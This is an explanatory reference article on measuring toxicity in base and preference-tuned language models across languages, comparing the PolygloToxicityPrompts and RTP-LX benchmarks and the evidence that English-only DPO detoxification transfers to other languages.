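# Toxicity of base and preference-tuned language models across languages and model sizes

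## What toxicity, preference tuning and language resources mean here

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of them respond to certain prompts, sometimes even harmless ones, with insults, slurs or obscenity. Developers reduce this with further training, particularly on judgements about which of two answers is better. Most of that work is in English, although people use the same models in many other languages.

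Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several models on English examples alone and measured large falls in toxicity across 17 languages. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, tested 62 models and found that, among the multilingual ones, toxicity tends to be higher in languages with fewer resources. Both findings can be true, since preference tuning can reduce toxicity in every language and still leave more of it in some, either because the tuning works less well there or because toxicity was higher to begin with. Telling these cases apart requires careful definitions.

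### From base model to preference-tuned model

A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts the model to make the piece that actually followed more probable. To generate a continuation of a prompt, software draws the next piece at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Neither training nor generation separates good text from bad, so if insults often follow a certain kind of sentence on the web, a good base model gives insults a high probability after such a sentence.

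Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how much toxic text the models of the time had learned from. They scored two collections of English web text, each of about eight million documents, and found that 2.1% of the documents in one and 4.3% in the other were toxic. OpenAI used the second collection to train GPT-2. They also generated 25 continuations per prompt with GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL. At least one continuation was toxic for 82–90% of the toxic prompts and 44–60% of the non-toxic prompts. Some innocuous prompts led every model to produce toxic text, and these tended to contain an opening quotation mark or a fragment such as "full of".

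Changing the training text changes how often a model produces toxic text, which is fair evidence that the training text is a cause. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, and the share of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 88% to 59%. Further training on toxic documents raised it from 88% to 96%. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, instead filtered the text before training. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents and reduced the share from 87% to 41%.

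Developers therefore train the model further after this first stage. In instruction tuning, they train it on example instructions paired with good answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this also helps the model follow instructions outside the training set. But instruction tuning doesn't show the model bad answers marked as bad, which preference tuning adds. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, and a person, or another model standing in for one, has picked the better answer. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

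In the older method of preference tuning, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to replace this procedure, which they describe as complex and often unstable.

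### How DPO works

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. It scores an answer by how much more probable the model in training makes that answer than the reference model does. Training then pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right)\right], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}
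$$

Here $s(y)$ is the score of an answer $y$, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

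A separate reward model is not needed because the reward can be written in terms of the language models' own probabilities. The best possible model under the older objective has a known form, and rearranging it gives the reward of an answer as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a lot of computation, but it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, because the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards.

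At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one. Then $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Updates are strongest on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

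Li and colleagues applied the method to toxicity using 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the preferred answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. This trains the model to continue prompts without toxicity, rather than to refuse them. One of their test prompts threatens to kill gay people. Before training, a small multilingual model called mGPT continued it with further threats; after training, it continued in the phrasing of a news report. The loss is computed only on English text. If toxicity also falls in Hindi or Korean, that is because the languages share the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the formula does not guarantee that it will fall.

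"Preference-tuned" means different things in the two studies. Li and colleagues tuned each model only on toxicity pairs, then compared it before and after tuning. Jain and colleagues mostly compared finished models from many developers, which they sorted into base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned groups, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, in the last group. These models differ in much besides their preference data, so a gap between the groups is weaker evidence about the effect of preference tuning, though it is closer to what users encounter.

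### What a toxicity score means

Both studies scored their continuations with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The API's homepage, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion, and describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end after 31 December 2026.

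A toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. As Welbl and colleagues point out, the classifier is undecided about a text that scores 0.5 and more certain that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic, but the second text is no worse than the first. Researchers conventionally count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

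The 0.5 threshold is better understood as a convention for comparing models than as an even chance that a given text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues did treat the score as a probability, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts of which half were toxic, a much higher share than in real text. Suppose the scores were exact probabilities on such a balanced set and were then applied to a collection in which 2 texts in 100 are toxic. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a 2% chance of toxicity, and a score of 0.9 to about 16%. Whether the threshold means the same thing in each language is a separate problem.

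### Three ways to average the scores

Researchers draw several continuations for each prompt, because a model may answer politely nine times and abusively the tenth. Let $P$ be the set of prompts, $K$ the number of continuations per prompt, and $t(c_{p,i})$ the score of continuation $i$ of prompt $p$. Average toxicity (AT) is the mean over everything:

$$
\mathrm{AT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} t(c_{p,i})
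$$

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) keeps only the worst continuation of each prompt:

$$
\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\max_{i}\, t(c_{p,i})
$$

Toxicity probability, which Jain and colleagues call empirical probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or more:

$$
\mathrm{TP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{i}\, t(c_{p,i}) \ge 0.5\right]
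$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise.

For example, suppose two prompts have three continuations each. Prompt A's continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and prompt B's all score 0.1. The mean scores are 0.3 and 0.1, which average to an AT of 0.20. The highest scores are 0.6 and 0.1, which average to an EMT of 0.35. One of the two prompts has a continuation above the threshold, so toxicity probability is 50%, although only one of the six continuations is toxic.

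EMT and toxicity probability also grow with the number of continuations sampled, since more continuations give more chances of a toxic one. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text without a prompt, its EMT was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. Li and colleagues sampled 25 short continuations per prompt, while Jain and colleagues sampled 10 much longer ones, so their raw figures are not directly comparable.

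### Relative reduction and transfer ratio

Proportions travel somewhat better. The relative reduction is the fall in toxicity from base to tuned model, divided by the base model's toxicity:

$$
R = \frac{T_{\mathrm{base}} - T_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{T_{\mathrm{base}}}
$$

The size of the reduction in toxicity still depends on the metric. If tuning lowers prompt A's worst continuation from 0.6 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, AT falls by 17%, EMT by 29% and toxicity probability by 100%.

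The transfer ratio divides the relative reduction in one language by the relative reduction in English, or in a stated group of high-resource languages. It is this reference's own calculation from published figures. In an invented example, tuning lowers AT from 0.20 to 0.05 in English and from 0.30 to 0.15 in a second language. Both fall by 0.15, but the relative reductions are 75% and 50%, so the transfer ratio is 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that the relative reductions were equal. The ratio does not measure how much toxicity remains. In this example, AT in the second language is one and a half times the English value before tuning and three times the English value afterward.

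Another advantage of proportions is that the relative reduction in AT would be the same even if the classifier scored every text in some language at half its proper value. The relative reduction in toxicity probability could change, because halving the scores would move some texts below the threshold.

### Resource levels

Languages vary enormously in how much text and labelled data they have. The usual measure comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. It uses the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of entries in two large catalogues to measure labelled datasets.

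| Class | Examples | Resources | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | Virtually none | 88.2% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian | Some text, almost no labelled data | 8.9% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao | A small set of labelled data | 0.8% | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 1.1% | 1.1 billion |
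| 4 | Russian, Korean | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 0.7% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Japanese | Plenty of both | 0.3% | 2.5 billion |

The label "low-resource" does not refer to a fixed part of this scale. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* covers only languages in classes 3, 4 and 5, which Jain and colleagues relabel as low-, medium- and high-resource in a footnote, so Indonesian counts as low-resource in their results. But in their limitations section, they write that the benchmark does not cover low-resource languages because toxicity classifiers are lacking, and there they clearly mean languages below class 3. Results for their low-resource group are therefore not direct evidence about languages in those lower classes, such as Zulu or Lao.

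*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little agreement on which languages qualify. *ABAQUS* (2026), which proposes a way to classify languages by their resources, counted 4,789 papers in the field's main archive that apply this or a similar label to a language. It observed that the label means something quite different for Basque than for the less-resourced dialects of Arabic. It is safer to give a language's class number or its name.

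The two questions are whether the reduction in toxicity from training on English holds in other languages, especially those with few resources, and whether it carries over better as models get larger.

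## How PolygloToxicityPrompts and RTP-LX were built

The two founding studies used different prompts. Jain and colleagues built their own collection, PolygloToxicityPrompts (PTP), mostly from web pages in 17 languages. Li and colleagues took theirs from *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a collection made for another purpose, in which professional translators had adapted English prompts by hand. The choice of prompts affects how much toxicity a test draws out of a model and which languages the test can cover.

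### From web pages to prompts

Jain and colleagues started with more than 100 million documents from mC4, a collection of web pages in many languages, and The Pile, a mostly English text collection. For English, they also used a part of The Pile that another researcher had filtered for obscene words. They scored every document with Perspective API. PTP covers the 17 languages that the API supports. Eleven are European (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech and Russian), and the other six are Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese.

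A random sample of these documents would have been almost entirely harmless, so Jain and colleagues divided the toxicity scale into four equal bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on) and sampled 6,250 documents from each band in each language. That makes 25,000 per language and 425,000 in total. They then cut each document in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored both halves. They found the middle by counting characters rather than words, because some languages, such as Japanese, do not put spaces between words. As a result, a prompt can stop partway through a word.

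The bands apply to whole documents, so a prompt from the top band is not always toxic itself. The toxic text may all be in the second half of the document, which is not part of the prompt. About half of the documents score 0.5 or more, a far higher share than in ordinary web text. AT on PTP is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an ordinary user will encounter toxic text.

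The prompts average about 400 tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), or very roughly 300 English words. Jain and colleagues print examples that include an angry forum post, a string of sexual insults and descriptions of pornographic videos, so some text that counts as toxic in PTP is obscene but not hostile to anyone.

Perspective API both selected the prompts and scored the models' continuations. If it scores Polish text too low, a Polish document has to be more toxic than an English one to reach the top band, which makes the Polish prompts more provocative. The same error lowers the scores of the Polish continuations, and the results do not show how far the two effects cancel out. Jigsaw, which runs the API, partly funded the work.

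### Why nine languages needed machine translation

The makers of mC4 had removed pages containing any word from a list of obscenities. In a sample of 5 million documents, Jain and colleagues found that fewer than one in 10,000 was toxic in nine languages (Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish). At that rate, they would have needed more than 62 million documents in a language to fill its top band. The shortage did not follow resource levels, since French and Arabic are both in class 5.

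To fill the gap, they took toxic documents from mC4 and The Pile and translated them into the nine languages with NLLB, a machine translation model from Meta. This produced about 70,000 prompts, which is 16.8% of PTP but nearly a third of the 225,000 prompts in those nine languages. If all the translations went into the upper two bands, where toxic text was missing, they make up more than 60% of the prompts there.

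Jain and colleagues compared the toxicity scores of the original and translated texts and found a correlation of 0.725, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They concluded that a small amount of translated data is not necessarily a problem. The correlation shows that more toxic originals tend to produce more toxic translations, but not that the translations are as toxic as the originals, because adding 0.1 to every translated score would leave the correlation unchanged.

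There is some evidence that scores shift in this way. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes the multilingual model Aya-101, machine-translated non-toxic English prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored the results with Perspective API. The API rated 5% more of the prompts as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. Either translation made the prompts ruder or the classifier gives higher toxicity scores to text in those four languages. In both cases, prompts that are equally toxic in English may not receive equal scores after translation.

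### How the models were run

Running 62 models on the full collection would have taken too much computing power, so Jain and colleagues used a smaller version with 5,000 prompts per language, again spread across the toxicity bands. They generated 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. A model tested in all 17 languages therefore produced 850,000 continuations.

Jain and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.7. At 1, the software follows the model's probabilities, and at lower values it favours the likelier tokens more strongly. They tried only 0.7 and note that other settings could give different levels of toxicity. If toxic continuations are often the less likely ones, a low temperature would make them rarer.

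Jain and colleagues tested the models without the separate filters that companies often add to their products to block toxic inputs or outputs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they switched off the safety settings of the service they used to access it.

They also gave each model no instructions beyond any template its documentation required, so a chat model received half a web page with no request to continue it. The model could continue the text, comment on it or decline to respond, and a polite refusal gets a low toxicity score just as a polite continuation does. This makes the comparison between base and tuned models harder to interpret, because tuning may have changed what a model does with the page as well as how toxic its language is.

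### How translators adapted RTP-LX

RTP-LX began with 1,000 English prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. About half were explicitly toxic; the rest were not, but came from texts that became toxic later. De Wynter and colleagues then had one professional translator per language adapt the prompts, a process they call transcreation. The translators saw how each original text continued so they could preserve its intent, and were free to use dialects they knew.

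The translators also replaced American references with local ones where they could. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington might become Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution. De Wynter and colleagues do not know how many prompts the translators changed. The translators reported that many American references, such as Donald Trump, needed no replacement, so the collection still leans towards American subjects.

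To correct for this, the team added 50 to 100 prompts written for each language other than English. The prompts had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English, and able to lead to text that would offend a native speaker. For example, a question about what a monarch does could lead to an offensive answer in Thailand, where criticizing the royal family can have legal consequences. Such prompts were hard to write, so the team took some from existing datasets in Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

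Three professional annotators per language, none of whom had worked on the translations, then labelled the prompts in eight categories: toxicity, bias, identity attack, insult, microaggression, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They rated overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and the other categories from 1 to 3. De Wynter and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It averaged 0.62, which they describe as substantial.

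Most RTP-LX prompts do not depend on obvious swear words. De Wynter and colleagues checked them against a multilingual list of toxic words and found matches in 24% on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. The rate was about 8 percentage points lower for the culture-specific prompts. PTP and RTP-LX test somewhat different things, because a document needed a high Perspective API score to enter PTP's upper bands, whereas RTP-LX deliberately includes prompts that an automatic classifier might miss.

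### What RTP-LX was for

De Wynter and colleagues built RTP-LX to test models as judges of toxicity. They asked ten models to label the prompts and compared these labels with human annotators' labels. The models often disagreed with the annotators. The study did not measure how toxic the models' own continuations were.

Li and colleagues later had their models continue RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages. This was a reasonable use of the prompts, since De Wynter's release notes for *RTP-LX* also recommend them for testing a model's guardrails. People had labelled every prompt, but Li and colleagues needed scores for the continuations, so their toxicity figures depend on the same automatic classifier as PTP's.

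The collection has grown from 28 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, to 38 by the count in *mR3* (2025). *XDecideBench* (2026) compares the labels for 200 English prompts with those for their counterparts in 37 other languages or regional varieties. The toxicity labels matched exactly in 46% of cases and differed by two or more levels in 17%. Exact agreement ranged from 23% for Slovak to 58% for Brazilian Portuguese. On average, annotators in the other languages rated toxicity about a quarter of a level lower than the English annotators did.

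The adapted prompts may be milder, or annotators in different places may have different standards. Either way, it is risky to assume that a prompt and its adaptation are equally provocative. This matters more for comparing the amount of toxicity between languages than for measuring the relative reduction within one language, where the base and tuned models continue the same prompts.

### Which prompts draw out the most toxicity

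Jain and colleagues compared PTP with RTP-LX and WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. WildChat is mostly in English, so they machine-translated 1,000 user messages spread across the four toxicity bands, using each message whole rather than cutting it in half. PTP consistently produced the highest average toxicity in the multilingual models.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* attributes the gap between PTP and RTP-LX mainly to length. PTP's prompts average about 400 tokens, while *RealToxicityPrompts*, the source of most of RTP-LX, limits its prompts to 128. A longer prompt gives a model more toxic text to imitate, and other researchers had found that long inputs can overcome a model's safety training. For WildChat, the paper suggests another reason, that preference tuning protects models better against the kind of message users send than against raw web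 text.

Length is a plausible explanation, but the collections also differ in where their text comes from, how toxic it is and how much of it is translated. The toxicity of the prompt matters, since Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the toxicity of prompts and continuations in PTP. A better test of length would shorten PTP's prompts and change nothing else.

Later results suggest that the ranking of the two datasets also depends on the model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often prompts from each dataset produced a harmful response from several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the ordinary instruction-tuned version, the rate was higher for PTP than for RTP-LX in English (4.8% against 2.3%), German (5.8% against 3.9%) and Italian (8.4% against 3.5%). For an "ablated" version, with part of its workings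 disabled, the rate was still much higher for PTP in English (20.4% against 8.0%), but slightly higher for RTP-LX in German and Italian.

The two teams also disagree about which method captures a culture better. Jain and colleagues argue that translated prompts can lose cultural nuance and so underestimate toxicity. De Wynter and colleagues reply that scraping text and scoring it by machine misses local expressions and subtler harms, because no native speakers take part. Both criticisms seem fair, though the first also applies to PTP's own machine translations, which weren't adapted to local conditions as RTP-LX's translations were.

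### Which models were tested in which languages

PTP has prompts in 17 languages, but Jain and colleagues tested only three model families in all of them: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya-101 and BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of the open multilingual model BLOOM. They tested most of the others in a few European languages or in a single language. The table lists the main tuned models and any base model from the same family that they tested in the same languages. B stands for billions of parameters.

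| Languages | Tuned models | Base models tested alongside |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya-101, BLOOMZ (five sizes) | None |
| English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Llama 2-Chat (7B, 13B, 70B), Tulu 2 (7B, 13B), Tulu 2-DPO (7B, 13B, 70B) | Llama 2 (7B, 13B) |
| The same five | Mistral Instruct 7B, Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B |
| The same five | Gemma Instruct 7B, OLMo Instruct 7B | None |
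| The same five, Dutch and Portuguese | StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | StableLM 2 1.6B |
| English | MPT Instruct 7B | MPT 7B |
| English | Archangel (7B, 13B), tuned TinyLlama 1.1B | None |
| Japanese | Swallow Instruct (7B, 13B, 70B) | Swallow 7B |
| Chinese | Qwen Chat 7B, Yi Chat 6B | None |
| Hindi | Airavata | OpenHathi 7B |

Jain and colleagues say they tested Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 in the ten most common languages in Llama 2's training data, but their results table lists only the five shown here. Most of their evidence on how size affects tuned models comes from these two model families, so it comes from languages with a great deal of text.

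The last column shows a bigger limitation, which is that none of the models tested in all 17 languages has its base model in the results. Calculating a relative reduction requires a base model and a tuned model in the same language, and outside the seven European languages, such pairs exist only for Japanese and Hindi. The published PTP results therefore show how toxic GPT-3.5-Turbo is in Indonesian or Korean, but not how much tuning reduced its toxicity in those languages. The before-and-after comparisons of Li and colleagues are much better suited to calculating transfer ratios.

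Neither study provides much evidence about languages with little text. PTP includes no languages below class 3, and by the class numbers de Wynter and colleagues list, Indonesian is the only one of its 17 languages in that class. Indonesian is also one of the nine languages that needed machine translation. Results for PTP's low-resource group therefore come from a single language, with partly translated prompts.

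RTP-LX includes Swahili, which is in class 2. Swahili is not among the 17 languages that Perspective API supports, so measuring toxicity in a model's Swahili continuations requires another classifier or human raters. De Wynter and colleagues also list Norwegian and standard Chinese in class 1, but at least for Chinese, this cannot reflect how much text is available, and Jain and colleagues count it as high-resource.

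## The case that toxicity training in English carries over to other languages

Li and colleagues argue that preference tuning on English text can reduce a model's toxicity in other languages, so developers don't need to collect toxic and non-toxic examples in each one. They note that other methods do need such examples, which researchers usually obtain by translating English data. Their claim is about how a model continues a text, and they accept that English training has carried over poorly when the aim is to make models refuse harmful requests.

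The evidence for this view comes partly from comparing finished models and partly from experiments in which researchers tuned a model in one language and tested it in others.

### Tuned models are less toxic than base models

Jain and colleagues found that the base models they tested had an average AT of 0.281, and that both groups of tuned models scored clearly lower. They report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. The gap was 0.40 for instruction-tuned models and 0.43 for preference-tuned models. Most models' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a d of 0.4 means AT was very roughly 0.08 lower. The two tuned groups barely differed (d = 0.02).

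The toxicity of continuations also correlated less strongly with the toxicity of prompts in tuned models. The correlation was 0.65 for base models, 0.49 for preference-tuned models and 0.44 for instruction-tuned models.

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model is more informative because the groups contain different models. The table shows this comparison for the European languages in which PTP has such pairs, with the relative reduction in brackets.

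| Base model | Tuned model | AT in English, French, German and Spanish | AT in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.271 to 0.093 (66%) | 0.256 to 0.101 (61%) |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.298 to 0.076 (74%) | 0.286 to 0.085 (70%) |
| Llama 2 7B | Tulu 2-DPO 7B | 0.271 to 0.096 (65%) | 0.256 to 0.122 (52%) |
| Llama 2 13B | Tulu 2-DPO 13B | 0.298 to 0.108 (64%) | 0.286 to 0.120 (58%) |
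| StableLM 2 1.6B | StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 0.303 to 0.173 (43%) | 0.269 to 0.171 (36%), with Dutch and Portuguese |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct 7B v0.1 | 0.273 to 0.184 (33%) | 0.237 to 0.197 (17%) |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | 0.273 to 0.220 (19%) | 0.237 to 0.251 (a rise of 6%) |

For the Llama 2 and StableLM families, the transfer ratio from the four high-resource languages to the others is between 0.81 and 0.94. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) notes that preference data is mostly in English, so these ratios are some evidence of transfer. But Zephyr 7B was slightly more toxic than its base model in Italian, which is an easy test because Italian is close to English and has plenty of text available.

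Tulu 2's developers released versions with and without DPO, which also helps separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning. In the four high-resource languages, DPO raised AT slightly at 7 billion parameters (0.087 to 0.096) and lowered it at 13 billion (0.135 to 0.108). Toxicity probability fell from 12.0% to 9.5% at 7 billion and from 24.4% to 14.3% at 13 billion. Most of the improvement over the base models therefore came before DPO.

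### The preference data seems to matter more than the method

Jain and colleagues also compared DPO with three other preference-tuning methods: PPO, a common form of the older reinforcement learning approach; IPO, which modifies DPO's loss to reduce overfitting; and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. They compared PPO, DPO and KTO on the Archangel models, versions of the original Llama tuned on the same data, and DPO, IPO and KTO on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The methods gave almost the same toxicity (d below 0.1), and Jain and colleagues suggest that the preference data may matter more than the method.

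The scores support this, but they also limit what the comparison can show. AT on English prompts was between 0.27 and 0.29 for the Archangel models and about 0.30 for TinyLlama, close to the average for base models. The results don't include either family's base model, so any reduction is unknown. If none of the methods reduced toxicity much with this data, their similar scores don't show that they would work equally well with data chosen to reduce toxicity.

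These models may also explain why the preference-tuned group as a whole did no better than the instruction-tuned group. There are more than a dozen of them, so they would have raised the group average considerably if Jain and colleagues included them all.

Jain and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma 7B, both tuned only on English preferences. The version tuned on AI preferences was less toxic in English, while the version tuned on human preferences was less toxic in the other languages. They suggest that AI judges may agree with Perspective API about toxicity more closely than people do. The differences look small, however. In both the high-resource and medium-resource language groups, AT was 0.133 for the human-feedback version and 0.136 for the AI-feedback version. The two versions also came from different developers, so something other than the source of the preferences could explain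 a gap.

### What DPO on English pairs did in 17 languages

Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems by tuning the models themselves. They used DPO to train each of six models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the 24,576 English pairs described earlier. They treat all six as base models, although Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, class one of them, Aya-23, as instruction-tuned.

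Li and colleagues updated every parameter of the two smallest models. For the four larger ones, they trained adapters, small add-on modules with less than 2% as many parameters as the model. Training took less than 12 hours for the small models and about 24 hours for most of the larger ones, so the intervention takes little compute.

Each model then continued about 1,000 RTP-LX prompts in each of 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt of up to 20 tokens each. The table gives averages over the 17 languages.

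| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Relative reduction | AT before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% | 0.121, 0.028 | 18.7, 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% | 0.122, 0.033 | 18.6, 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% | 0.139, 0.054 | 19.1, 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% | 0.142, 0.061 | 14.3, 17.0 |
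| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% | 0.184, 0.063 | 16.3, 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% | 0.150, 0.062 | 15.8, 18.3 |

These reductions are large and do not depend on the choice of metric, since AT also fell by 57% to 77%. They hold for models built to be multilingual, such as mGPT and BLOOM, and for the Llama models, which were trained mostly on English text. The smaller reductions at 7 and 8 billion parameters may be due to the adapters rather than to model size.

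English is one of the 17 languages, so part of each average reduction is not transfer, but that part must be small. Even if mGPT's toxicity probability in English had fallen from 100% to zero, the average for the other 16 languages would still have fallen from 43.5% to 4.1%, a relative reduction of 90%. The same calculation gives at least 54% for Aya-23, the lowest of the six. Because the reduction in English can't exceed 100%, the transfer ratio for the 16 languages taken together is at least 0.90 for mGPT and 0.54 for Aya-23.

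Results in some languages were weaker than the average. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and Arabic also had one of the smallest percentage falls. These four languages have the least text in the model's training data. The largest reductions were in Romance and Germanic languages. Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to neurons that respond to toxic text in many languages, and they expect it to be weaker for languages that the model represents less similarly to English.

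The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. Its reliance on Perspective API restricted it to high- and mid-resource languages, and Li and colleagues did not examine how much culture-specific toxicity fell. The continuations were also only twenty tokens long, or about fifteen English words, which is enough to show whether a model continues an insult from the prompt but not what it would write over several paragraphs.

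### What the reduction cost

The continuations became less fluent as measured by perplexity, which rose by 13% to 37%. Perplexity is higher when a second model, here mT5-XL, assigns a lower probability to a continuation given its prompt. When Li and colleagues changed mGPT more strongly at each training step, toxicity fell further and perplexity rose further.

Li and colleagues offer a fairly benign explanation for the drop in fluency. More abuse is the natural continuation of an abusive prompt, so a model that changes the subject will seem less fluent even if its sentences are good. This is probably part of the answer, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar drop after DPO in both of the Aya models they tuned, even though they measured fluency on harmless sentences such as "The door was already open".

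The results on diversity are mixed. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.78 to 0.66 in Aya-23 and from 0.80 to 0.74 in Llama 3, but rose very slightly in both BLOOM models. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that DPO increased diversity, but they counted distinct words that had not appeared in the prompt. A model that stops repeating the prompt will score higher on their measure, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

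To check whether tuning did wider damage, Li and colleagues gave BLOOM 7.1B three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is only partly reassuring, because the model was already weak and its scores had less room to fall than a stronger model's. On one test, MMLU, it answered 27% to 29% of the questions correctly before tuning, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

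### A repeat of the experiment on later models

Neplenbroek and colleagues came closest to replicating the earlier experiment. They used the same English pairs, the same 17 RTP-LX languages and the same sampling settings, and tuned Aya 23 8B, Aya Expanse 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the instruction-tuned versions, which people mostly use. Before further training, EMT in languages other than English averaged between 0.47 and 0.54. Most of the models in the earlier experiment had started at similar levels, so the developers' tuning had not solved the toxicity problem on these prompts.

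DPO reduced toxicity in all four models, in English and in the other languages. The effect was strongest in the two Aya models and Llama 3.1. The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to a few older models.

A model tuned on English might reply to a German insult in polite English, which a toxicity score alone would count as a reduction in German toxicity. In their replication, Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore scored only continuations in the language of the prompt. Llama 3.1 did switch language more often after DPO, and they show an example in which its continuation of a German prompt was no longer toxic but also no longer in German. The Aya models did not switch more often, so for them, at least, the reduction in toxicity was not a side effect of switching languages.

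One author and an outside annotator also read the 100 most toxic and 100 least toxic continuations that each model produced before tuning, in English and two other languages. In the least toxic ones, the models often treated the abusive prompt as part of a quotation or a headline. After DPO, the models did the same with prompts that had previously led to abuse. For instance, Aya Expanse continued one string of insults as a statement that a Canadian family had made to the press, and mGPT turned a threat into a news report, as described earlier. The tuned models may have learned to present abuse as quoted or reported speech as much as to avoid it.

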